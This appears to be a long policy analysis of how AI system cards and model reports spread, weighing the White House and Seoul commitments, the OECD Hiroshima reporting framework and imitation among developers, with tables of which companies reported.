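| The general public | A reputation for responsible AI |
| The company's own staff | Agreement between departments on who does what |

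These motives overlap with several explanations for the spread of system cards. Some companies were preparing for laws, and others were thinking of their customers. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, was among those thinking of their customers, according to its account in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. A company can pursue any of these aims by publishing a general account of its governance, without test results for a model.

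Many interviewees valued the internal work most. To fill in the form, legal, technical and management staff had to agree on how the company handled risk, and this sometimes exposed gaps. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also describes better communication within companies as an unexpected benefit. The claim is plausible, although people who have spent weeks getting departments to cooperate have some reason to call the exercise worthwhile. Counting system cards would miss any such benefit.

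To prepare their reports, some companies mainly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to collect new data and write additional documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the process to their own departments. Companies that sell to other businesses often had documents for clients but little experience of writing for the public. If the framework has led any companies to publish new information, it is most likely these less practised ones.

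Some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. The researchers also came to prefer giving companies credit for openness when they publish a report, because they thought crude rankings would encourage companies to write for the score. But a careful company then gains little over a careless one. Bogen and colleagues made the related point that companies seeking a better reputation have less reason to take part if outsiders cannot tell whose practices are stronger.

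### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency of the G7. Companies now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and answer the questions most relevant to that role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for explanation, so that the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice. New questions cover AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD also simplified the form to attract smaller organisations.

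These changes address some of the complaints about the first version, and the tick boxes have already produced usable figures. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch built or deployed agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight assessed the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it could reach. Such figures would have been hard to extract from the essays of 2025. But they only count what companies report about themselves, and the OECD still does not verify the answers.

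More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to complete the new form, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list. The OECD first set the cut-off for its next analysis at 1 September 2026 and later gave the date as 15 January 2027, so the others may still file. Even so, this is a modest rate of follow-through on a public promise to an intergovernmental body, given that the form takes an afternoon to complete.

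The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. About half came from first-round participants. Nine came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participant in the first round. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process during its own G7 presidency, had supplied the largest group in 2025. This suggests that encouragement from a company's home government brings in reports, although the French organisations may also have been responding to the simpler form or to European law.

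Many of the new participants are unlikely to publish a system card because they are not known for developing models of their own. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. The OECD can learn more about how organisations that use AI govern it by including them in the framework, but this also means that the number of Hiroshima reports can rise without more developers reporting on their models.

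*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic criticism of the new form, which is that it does not ask companies which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. The OECD mentions particular areas of risk in the answer options and invites companies to describe uses that could pose intolerable risk, but a company could still describe its risk management at length without naming a single risk. If it reported that it does red-teaming and filters its model's output, a reader would not know whether either measure related to biological weapons. In Anthropic's system card, by contrast, a reader can trace the virology scores to the threshold they bear on, and then to the safeguards on the public model.

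Saeri and colleagues found the same gap beyond the framework when they examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but companies rarely tied a measure to a specific risk. The researchers counted Hiroshima reports as evidence of how a company governs AI but excluded model cards, which they regarded as documents about individual systems.

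Saeri and colleagues hope that AI reporting will develop as climate reporting did, from scattered voluntary statements to a common format and then to legal duties. The comparison gives more reason to hope for better information than to hope that voluntary reporting will change what companies do, because the example of changed behaviour they cite involved a legal duty. British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report.

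### Which leading developers have reported

Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not among the organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new form. Anthropic filed a report anyway, but Meta and xAI have not filed one in either round.

| Company | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
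| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, though it pledged to |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta and Mistral AI were both on the task force that helped to shape the first questionnaire, so they knew about the framework when they did not submit reports. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 organisations had submitted a report by the time of their study. OpenText, a Canadian software company on the task force, has submitted one since. Members could influence the questions without agreeing to answer them, so membership was never strong evidence that a company was willing to report.

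Only seven of the 26 companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments have filed a Hiroshima report: Salesforce and the six companies in the table that filed at least once. All seven had signed the White House commitments, and none of the ten companies that signed only in Seoul has filed. Eligibility explains part of this, because of the rule that kept out companies from the United Arab Emirates, but xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung are all from OECD countries. The numbers are small, but companies that answer one government request seem more willing to answer another, which is what a selection effect would produce. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the questionnaire for any greater openness among these seven.

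### The effect on system cards

The questionnaire is unlikely to have introduced system cards at the leading developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing them when the OECD launched the framework. Large developers used such documents to answer its questions, so the influence ran mainly from the cards to the Hiroshima reports. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described publishing the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card as common practice.

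The code of conduct is a more plausible influence on those companies than the questionnaire, because it is older and refers directly to reports on new releases. Anthropic lists it among the commitments that its system cards help to meet. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already promised the White House much the same thing in July 2023, and nobody can now separate the effects of the two requests. The code may have helped to keep companies publishing cards, or to broaden what the cards cover. Unlike the White House, the G7 asked for evaluations of human rights risks and for up-to-date reports, so the code's influence would be easiest to detect in changes to those parts of the cards.

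The framework could more plausibly have influenced other companies. Fujitsu, NTT and Rakuten develop language models, but none signed the White House or Seoul commitments. When they prepared their Hiroshima reports, they had to tell the public whether they documented their models' capabilities and limits. They could also read how OpenAI or Google had answered the same question. A company that thought its own answer was weak might have decided to publish a report with its next model.

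The available evidence gives a reason to doubt that this happens often. In its review of the first 20 submissions, the OECD found that companies serving consumers publish model cards or system cards, while those selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. Suppose a telecoms company sells a language model to banks and hospitals and gives each of them a confidential file on its tests. It can answer the question in its Hiroshima report truthfully by describing this arrangement. Its customers have what they need, and the OECD does not ask to see the file. The company would need another reason to publish the results as well, such as wanting to attract outside developers or expecting a regulator to ask for them.

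The additional documents that some participants wrote for the first round also do not show whether the framework leads companies to publish system cards. They show that the questionnaire can lead a company to write things down, but they supported answers about the organisation, and Ema and colleagues did not report that any were model reports. The interviews took place within weeks of the first submissions, too early to show what companies would do at their next release. Bogen and colleagues asked survey participants whether completing the form had encouraged changes to internal policy, but a company can change its internal policy without publishing a system card.

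A better test would compare the model releases of Fujitsu, NTT and Rakuten before and after April 2025, when each filed its first report. All three filed again in 2026, so each company's two reports could also show whether it describes its practice differently. If one of them had relied on contracts in 2025 and then begun to publish safety results with each new model, the framework would be a plausible cause. But two laws could also explain the change. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, weeks after those first reports, and the EU AI Act was pushing companies that sell models in Europe in the same direction. The comparison would need to include similar companies that faced the same laws but never filed a report.

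## The case that government promises spread system cards

The case for the promises is that the White House turned a voluntary practice of a few developers into an expectation for 15 companies within two months, faster than Congress could have passed a law. This doesn't depend on a government having invented the system card. OpenAI had published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments. The argument is mainly about the White House promise, because the Seoul drafters already regarded public reporting as current practice by May 2024, and the OECD's questionnaire came later.

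### What supporters have claimed

Joe Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said they would help the industry meet its obligation to Americans to develop safe technology, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The White House predicted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises would "help drive safe, secure, and trustworthy development of AI technology".

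Donald Trump has since used the same method. After six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026, he spoke of "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Presidents of both parties have vouched for voluntary promises, but they did so while announcing their own agreements, before anyone could know the results.

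A year after the commitments were made, Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, called them "a foundation for a lot of the work here with policy makers", and with governments elsewhere. This is credit from a signatory, but it concerns Amazon's dealings with governments, not what Amazon publishes about its models.

Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how possible policies worked in practice. The last reason applies well to system cards, since a legislator deciding whether to require model reports can read dozens of real ones and see which parts are useful. But not all of them thought promises were enough. Chris Painter of METR, the research non-profit, expected that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

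### What companies listed under the reporting promise

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a 2024 accord on AI and elections. It asked each company what it had done about each numbered promise. The published correspondence begins with an email from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025) and includes replies from seven White House signatories.

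| Company | What it offered on public model reports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards, including those for DALL·E 3, GPT-4o, o1 and Sora |
| Google | Model cards and technical reports for its Gemini and Gemma models, and guidance for others on writing them |
| Inflection | A plan to publish regular reports and technical papers |
| Palantir | Its statement of AI ethics principles |
| Amazon | No model report, in a general statement about safety work |
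| Stability AI | No model report, in a list of safety and security measures |
| Microsoft | Nothing, because its reply covered only the election accord |

The lower rows are weaker evidence than they look because Amazon and Stability AI did not address the eight commitments one by one. Either company could have published a report and not mentioned it in the email.

OpenAI's answer fits the promise most closely. It described system cards as covering safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted". The White House list has the same items in the same order and nearly the same words. OpenAI also noted that "since signing the voluntary commitments" it had published cards for DALL·E 3, an image generator, and for GPT-4's ability to read images.

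None of this shows that the promise caused the cards. When a company lists an existing practice as fulfilment of a promise, it shows only that the practice and the promise agree. Google's reply introduces the company's record as "building on work that we started back in 2014", nine years before the White House asked for any promises. OpenAI was also publishing system cards before it signed. The close match in wording is ambiguous too, because OpenAI may have shaped its cards to the White House list, or the White House may have based its list on cards that OpenAI had already published.

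OpenAI also mentioned the promise in its GPT-4o system card of August 2024, writing that it was sharing the card in line with its own commitment to building AI safely and "consistent with" its voluntary commitments to the White House. This is better evidence than a letter to a think tank, because OpenAI volunteered it in the card itself. The wording shows that OpenAI considered the card part of keeping its promise, but not whether it would have published the card without the promise.

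OpenAI's reply to the Brennan Center describes an activity that more clearly began after the promise. OpenAI wrote that, "after making the voluntary commitments", it started a working group in the Frontier Model Forum so that developers could warn one another confidentially about dangerous capabilities. It listed this under the commitment on reporting vulnerabilities. The case for the White House would be much stronger if a company had written that it began publishing model reports after signing, in order to keep the promise, but none of the seven replies contains such a statement.

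Google and OpenAI also counted their response to one government request as progress on another. Under the White House commitment to share information, Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI listed its attendance at the Seoul summit. This supports Kellogg's description of the 2023 commitments as a foundation. It also shows that a company can easily add to its list of achievements without disclosing more about any model.

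### Anthropic's record of its own promises

Anthropic keeps the most systematic public record of voluntary commitments. At launch, the page listed 72 promises made over 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Its entry on public model reports leaves out the White House commitments.

Changing politics in Washington cannot explain that omission. In the November 2024 version, from the last weeks of Biden's presidency, Anthropic listed the White House commitments fourth of eight at the bottom of the page, but did not connect them with model cards or any other activity on the page, even red-teaming and security, which they plainly cover. The missing link therefore probably reflects how Anthropic organised the page and is weak evidence of why it publishes system cards. Although Anthropic had removed material earlier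 in 2025, the White House commitments were still fourth on the list it published that August.

Anthropic's commitments page also saves work. In its report in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company answered several questions by referring readers to sections of that page. Once a company has written one good account of its practices, it can document each further promise with little work. That makes companies more willing to sign, but it also means later promises may add few new facts.

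### How a promise could change what a company publishes

A promise can turn one developer's habit into an expectation for all signatories. Before July 2023, a developer that released a model without a safety report was only declining to follow OpenAI's practice. After that, a signatory that did so with a covered model was breaking its word, and rivals that had spent weeks on their own reports had grounds to complain. Trump described the 2026 agreement similarly, saying the companies are "going to be policing each other", as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). On this account, promises support peer pressure by establishing what the companies can hold one another to.

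The replies suggest that the companies only partly shared the expectation. They all had the same list of contents, but under the common heading the White House had created, OpenAI responded with system cards and Palantir with ethics principles.

The promise could help staff inside a company who want to publish. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on Thursday, and the safety team has run its tests but not written them up. If the team can argue only that a report would be good practice, the product manager can reply that it can wait until next month. A promise lets the team add that the chief executive told the White House the company would publish these results. The company's lawyers may support the team if they worry that the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case.

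This is perhaps the most plausible way for an unenforced promise to work, and the hardest to observe. Such arguments happen in private, and none of the companies' accounts describes one. The White House also gave the staff nobody to appeal to if the product manager won. Under the 2026 agreement, Rugaber and colleagues write, each company agreed to form a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors, and a safety team whose work reaches the board is harder to overrule quietly.

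Critics outside the company can also use the text. The White House listed self-replication as one of the capabilities companies should test for. A year later, Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, and asked Meta why. A Meta spokesperson conceded that the company did not test for self-replication specifically, but said it did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. The public learned this because a journalist could ask about a specific line in a document Meta had signed.

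Similarly, the Brennan Center found no public material on how Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI were meeting the White House commitments, but all three sent it accounts of their work after it wrote to them. Inflection and Palantir addressed all eight commitments in order. The promise led these companies to explain their work, though in emails to a think tank rather than in reports on their models.

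A written account lets outsiders spot small changes in what a company says it publishes, as Anthropic's page shows. In November 2024, Anthropic wrote that it published a model card or addendum "with each new model release". By August 2025, this had become "each new model family release", which covers fewer launches. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, because elsewhere on the 2024 page it had already said that only new model families received a card. But an outsider who notices the new wording can ask which models will go without one.

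This mechanism is weak because critics can demand only what the text of a promise contains. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. For example, the White House had asked companies to give outsiders incentives to report flaws, and a reward scheme that excluded many problems with the models arguably complied. A company could treat the reporting promise the same way by publishing a thin document with the right headings.

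Finally, a promise could reach companies that had no habit of reporting. This matters most for the claim that promises *spread* system cards, rather than just keep OpenAI and Google reporting as they already did. But the companies' own accounts are least encouraging on this point. In January 2025, 18 months after it signed, Inflection wrote that "we plan to provide regular public reports". Palantir said that most of the commitments were designed for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and that developing such models was not its main business.

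Stability AI did develop such models, and it reported changes after signing in September 2023. It set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024 and adopted an internal policy on responsible development that September. Its promise to the White House may have contributed to both, although Stability AI attributed the programme to its general "commitment to responsible AI practices". The promise may have led Stability AI to test its models more carefully without leading it to publish what it found.

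### What the view predicts

If the promises caused system cards to spread, Cohere and Nvidia, for example, should have started or increased their reporting soon after they signed in September 2023, not only when a close competitor published a system card.

If the promise worked, the biggest changes should appear among companies that had published little before. OpenAI's record may still look much the same before and after July 2023, because the company had less room to improve. A good test should therefore include the smaller signatories but exclude those, like Palantir, that had few models to report on.

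If the promises shaped the reports, signatories should also have added material the White House requested, such as results on bias and adversarial testing, before material it did not request, such as sections on training data. There was an early sign against this in 2024, when Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even where companies claimed thorough red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results". The companies that signed only in Seoul, such as xAI and Zhipu, never accepted the detailed White House list, so their reports should on average be thinner than those of comparable White House signatories.

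If the promises spread system cards, signatories should publish them more often than similar companies that never signed, even when publishing is inconvenient. If the promises worked mainly by making it politically damaging not to publish, their effect should have weakened after the officials who obtained them left office in January 2025. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic argued for a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, partly so that companies could not withdraw these disclosures as their models became more powerful.

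## The case that developers copied one another

Four of the seven companies that made promises at the White House on 21 July 2023 had already published reports on their models. One of those reports, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, covered almost everything the White House asked for. On the imitation view, developers were already copying the practice from one another, and the White House wrote down what the leading companies were doing anyway.

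### Model reports before the White House commitments

The model card began mostly at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. The paper was presented at a conference in January 2019, and eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses. They had in mind cases such as commercial face-analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, which researchers exposed only after the software was in use. Their template has nine sections, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations, but none on weapons or cyberattacks. The main requirement is that developers break down test results by group, so that a reader can see whether a smile detector, one of the paper's two examples, works equally well on men and women of different ages.

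In February 2022, Meta called model cards "a broadly accepted standard for model documentation". Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why the company wanted something broader. A product like Instagram combines many models with other software and human decisions, so a card about one model reveals little about the product. Meta's first system card, dated 23 February 2022, explained to ordinary users how Instagram ranks the posts in their feed. In June 2023, a month before the White House signing, Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced the release of 22 system cards for the two products, which, like the first card, were not safety reports on language models.

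OpenAI's first document of this kind came out in April 2022 with DALL·E 2, an image generator. The company titled it "Risks and Limitations" and later called it a system card. A news article archived in the AI Incident Database contrasts this release with that of GPT-3, which OpenAI gave to some commercial users while scholars were still probing it for bias. The journalist had asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team whether that order made sense, and Agarwal replied that perhaps it should change for future models. The article is weak evidence that such questions led OpenAI to publish the document, but it shows that scholars and the press were questioning the company's releases well before it made any promise to the White House.

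OpenAI published the GPT-4 card on 14 March 2023, at the back of a 98-page technical report. Willison (2023), in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, found the appendices especially interesting, including the examples of harmful outputs before and after OpenAI tried to suppress them. *GPT-4 System Card* covers 12 areas of risk. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, 11 months before the White House commitments, and more than 50 took part. It compared an early version of the model with the one it launched to show the effect of its safeguards. A preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had cherry-picked its examples, and that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

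Three more reports followed before the signing. Google's technical report on PaLM 2, from May 2023, includes results on toxic output and on how much training data the model had memorised. Anthropic released Claude 2 with a model card on 11 July. Meta's Llama 2 paper, with a section on safety and a model card in the appendix, came out on 18 July. The July documents are weaker evidence for imitation than the older ones, because a company about to sign a promise on the 21st presumably knew the text by the 18th and may have published with it in mind. It is much harder to believe that OpenAI had the promise in mind when it began its tests in 2022.

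The table compares the White House text with the card OpenAI had published four months earlier. The first five rows are the areas the White House singled out for red-teaming.

| White House, July 2023 | OpenAI's card for GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons |
| Cyber capabilities | Cybersecurity, including help with social engineering |
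| System interaction and tool use | Interactions with other systems |
| Self-replication | ARC's test of copying itself and gathering resources |
| Societal risks such as bias | Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service |
| Limitations that affect appropriate use | Hallucinations and overreliance |
| Results of adversarial testing | Findings from outside experts, with examples from before and after the safeguards |

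The White House also wanted companies to report appropriate and inappropriate uses. Mitchell and colleagues had already included a place for out-of-scope uses in their intended-use section.

The drafters probably did not arrive at this list independently, since OpenAI was one of the companies making the promise. At the end of the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had also encouraged other developers to adopt steps such as building evaluations with real-world use in mind and checking for dangerous abilities that might emerge in future models.

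### Why organisations grow alike

The best-known theory of such copying comes from DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article *The iron cage revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), which Beckert (2010) described as one of the most cited in sociology. They start from the paradox that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, people who rationally try to change them make them more and more similar. They explain this by three processes, which they call coercive, mimetic and normative.

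Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on. It can take the form of persuasion or an invitation as well as a law, so the White House commitments count as coercive in this sense even though they carried no penalty. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer copying to government influence as an explanation. Anyone who uses it to argue for copying has to show that the other two processes account for most of the spread of system cards.

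Mimetic change is imitation under uncertainty. When an organisation has unclear goals or works with technology it does not fully understand, its managers tend to copy others that seem to be doing well. AI developers in 2023 were in much this position. They had no accepted test of whether a language model was safe to release and no agreed amount to disclose, and a nervous lawyer could see dangers in saying too much or too little. Following OpenAI's list of contents was an easy way to decide what to disclose, and if something went wrong, a company could defend itself by saying it had done what the market leader did.

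*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a 1997 study of how companies chose investment banks to advise them on acquisitions, distinguished copying what many others do, copying particular kinds of company, such as large or successful ones, and copying whatever seemed to have worked. Uncertainty made companies copy common choices more and, in some cases, copy particular kinds of company more. It did not make them copy what had worked more, which they did only when the results were very visible. A developer can easily see that OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, but it cannot see whether a card ever prevented any harm. If the finding applies to AI developers, system cards could spread widely without anyone knowing whether they work.

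Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and networks and bring the same idea of proper work to different employers. Model cards have this kind of support. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists guidebooks, writing tools and courses that teach people to write them. One is a lesson from Code.org, which teaches computing to schoolchildren. Most people who upload models to Hugging Face have never promised a government anything, so the basic habit of documenting models clearly spread without such promises. But most of those cards are far from a leading developer's system card, and a norm of describing training data and intended use may not lead developers to test for bioweapons risk. The study also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so some people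 may have written them simply to gain users.

Large companies were also using cards by the time of the White House commitments in 2023. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, published the same month, described model and data cards as research ideas that had found use "especially among larger corporations".

### Routes from one company to another

Ideas about model reports can spread when staff change employers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 and a 2022 paper from Anthropic on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Eight people co-wrote both cited papers, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped found Anthropic. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the model cards paper, later moved from Google to Hugging Face, which now offers developers a guide to writing the cards. These moves made it easy for the idea to spread, but they don't prove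 that any particular card exists because somebody changed jobs.

Outside evaluators can run the same test on several developers' models. ARC examined both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, and its evaluation team later became METR. Microsoft and Meta signed the same White House commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Transformer reported that a year later they did not appear to test for self-replication. Contact with ARC explains this difference better than the commitments do, although four companies are too few to prove it.

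The Frontier Model Forum has given its members another way to compare methods, partly through technical reports on how developers assess dangerous capabilities. The earliest system cards were published before the Forum existed, so it cannot have influenced them.

Reviewers may influence what goes into a card more than the Forum does, because their work is public and specific. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades developers on a fixed list of disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* gave GPT-4 a point for data curation because of one section of its system card, but no point for data augmentation, because the reviewers found nothing about it. They also recorded whether each disclosure was new. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credited Anthropic for a passage in the Claude 4 card about how the company acquired training data. A company that misses a point can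 look up a rival that earned it, read the passage, and write a similar one for its next model.

### Traces of copying in the documents

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the GPT-4 card that it had taken inspiration "from the concepts of model cards and system cards". It cited the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's announcement of its Instagram card, and its own document for DALL·E 2. OpenAI repeated the acknowledgement in its *GPTV System Card* (2023), which covers GPT-4's ability to read images, and in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

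However, OpenAI took only the name and the decision to examine a whole product from Meta, which still uses the term differently. Meta's *System cards* is a collection of guides meant to help people understand how its AI products work, and the one on feed ranking does not cover weapons. The 1997 study of acquisitions also found that imitation can make organisations' practices more varied, and OpenAI's borrowing from Meta seems to be an example.

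OpenAI borrowed some of the substance too. It chose its testers' fields of expertise partly based on risks that others had observed in language models, citing a 2021 survey of harms by researchers mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It also cited Anthropic when describing how it had trained the launch version of GPT-4 for "helpfulness and harmlessness".

The spread of the term "system card" is harder to credit to the White House, which called these documents "transparency reports". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) used the older name, but by Claude 4 the company had switched to "system card", which was OpenAI's term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as a common label for reports from the leading companies. Anthropic may have switched because its reports had grown to cover more of the safeguards around a model. Google has mostly kept "model card", the name its own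 researchers coined. A label is also a small thing to copy, and copying it doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote a report at all.

Reports on AI agents show a similar pattern. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from three close rivals. The White House had asked for attention to tool use but not for separate reports on agents. The three companies may have copied one another, or they may have reached the same solution independently, since all were launching agents at about the same time.

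Copying is also hard to establish for safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and in 2025 several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, or models that replicate themselves. These developers may have copied one another, or they may all have been responding to the European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, which covers manipulation and loss of control.

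Two phrases in OpenAI's system cards from the autumn of 2023 suggest that the White House promise had some influence. In the card on GPT-4's image-reading, OpenAI described evaluations of the model's "fitness for deployment", which is the White House's wording. In a footnote to the DALL·E 3 card, it explained that its red-teaming had not focused on "system interactions and tool use" or on self-replication, because the image generator made little difference to those risks. The White House had listed the same two subjects consecutively, in almost the same words, about ten weeks earlier. Because OpenAI explained why it left them out, it was probably working from a checklist. The checklist may have been its own, since the GPT-4 card had covered both subjects, but the footnote is some of the best textual evidence against the view that developers only copied one another.

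### Two objections to the imitation view

A government can take a practice from the best companies and still be the reason that other companies adopt it. The White House also added a commitment, absent from GPT-4's card, to report on every significant new model within scope. Without that commitment, a developer could have published one card in March 2023 and none afterwards and broken no promise.

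Defenders of the imitation view can answer that leading developers soon went beyond their promises to the White House. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when its latest model card was for Claude 2, Anthropic said it would release model cards with "all future model releases", including models too weak to be covered by the July scope clause. When it published catastrophic-risk tests for Claude 3, it described them as a commitment from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. But the first example is less independent of government than it looks, because Anthropic wrote the page at the British government's request before the Bletchley summit.

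In a passage of the state's frontier AI law quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), California's legislators wrote that major developers had "voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks. They did not mention Seoul, where governments had asked developers to publish them. The legislators were arguing that voluntary reporting had become too uneven, so their account of how it began is weak evidence about the cause.

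The answer to the first objection is therefore convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would probably have kept publishing even if they had not signed. It is much less convincing for companies that had published little before they signed.

If developers copied one another, we also need to explain why some never adopted system cards. Companies may copy those they regard as peers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* supports this to some extent, finding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish cards on catastrophic risks, while companies selling agent platforms to businesses define safety mainly as legal compliance and data security. A business-software company that copies its closest competitors will therefore produce more paperwork on data security and no system card. Other developers may copy the format of a system card with little effort. *OmniCompliance-100K* describes the card for Mixtral,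 a model that the French company Mistral AI released in late 2023, as offering benchmark scores but little on safety testing.

This explanation can easily become circular if researchers choose a company's peers after seeing whether it published a system card, because they can pick peers that did the same. To avoid this, they need to identify the peers before they look at the company's reports, for example from the rivals it names in its benchmark tables. The case of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI shows that copying rivals cannot be the whole explanation. Moonshot has compared its models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently regards them as competitors, yet its agent tied for last place in the index, with information on only one of eight safety topics. Moonshot may care about matching its rivals' scores but not their reputation for caution, or it may lack the staff to run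 the tests.

### What should happen if developers copy

If developers publish model reports because their rivals do, a company's first serious report should come after those of its closest rivals, regardless of when it signed a commitment. Developers that never signed should publish about as often as signatories with similar customers and resources. DeepSeek is the obvious test case because it signed neither set of commitments.

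If developers copied one another, then when a prominent developer adds a new kind of test or chapter to its system card, others should add something similar within a few releases, whether or not a government has asked for it. Items that a government requested but no leading developer reports should remain rare. Companies that share evaluators or have exchanged many staff should produce the most similar cards.

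Imitation can also make reporting worse. If OpenAI or Google released an important model with a late or thin report and suffered little for it, we would expect other developers to publish later or less thorough reports too, including developers that had promised to publish them.

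## Whether signing changed what companies published

Two sets of scores come closest to testing whether signing led companies to report more, and neither shows that signing was enough. Seven of the 16 White House signatories earned no credit for publishing safety results by the end of 2024. A year later, DeepSeek, which had signed nothing, ranked in the same band for transparency as OpenAI and Google. The best evidence that the promise had an effect comes from IBM and Nvidia, which reported more than most of the companies that signed with them.

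### What the White House signatories had reported by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no items from the wording of the eight commitments. They counted only what a company had published itself by 31 December 2024, not newspaper stories or leaks. A zero means they found no adequate evidence, so the company may still have done the work. They scored a product instead of a flagship model for Palantir and Scale AI, which mostly build on other companies' models.

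Seven of the 30 items come from the promise to publish model reports:

| Item | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 | What the scorers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | Any public account of what the model or product can do |
| Limitations | 12 | Faults of this model, not of AI in general |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | Intended uses |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | Prohibited or unintended uses |
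| Safety evaluations | 5 | Results on severe risks such as weapons or child safety |
| Societal risks | 7 | Effects such as unfairness and bias |
| Adversarial testing | 5 | Results, not only methods |

The companies earned 55 of the 64 points available for the first four items, which describe the product, and 17 of the 48 available for the last three, which concern safety.

Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on capabilities to market forces. The 15 points for inappropriate uses probably have just as little to do with the promise, because the scorers accepted terms of service and usage policies, which a company's lawyers would write even without a promise to the White House. High scores on these items are therefore weak evidence of any effect from signing.

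The promise could have had more effect on whether companies published safety results, which are expensive to produce and sometimes embarrassing. Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI earned none of the three safety points. Palantir and Scale AI could argue that they had no large model of their own to report on, but Stability AI and Adobe both had well-known image generators.

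The scorers required more than the White House did. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some safety evaluations and still missed that point. Cohere, for instance, had tested its model for toxicity and bias, and Microsoft had no results on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the promise covered only the evaluations a company conducted, so a company that tested only for toxicity and published the results would have kept that part of the promise. On this looser reading, ten of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations. The lower figure of five is better understood as the number that published tests for severe risks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

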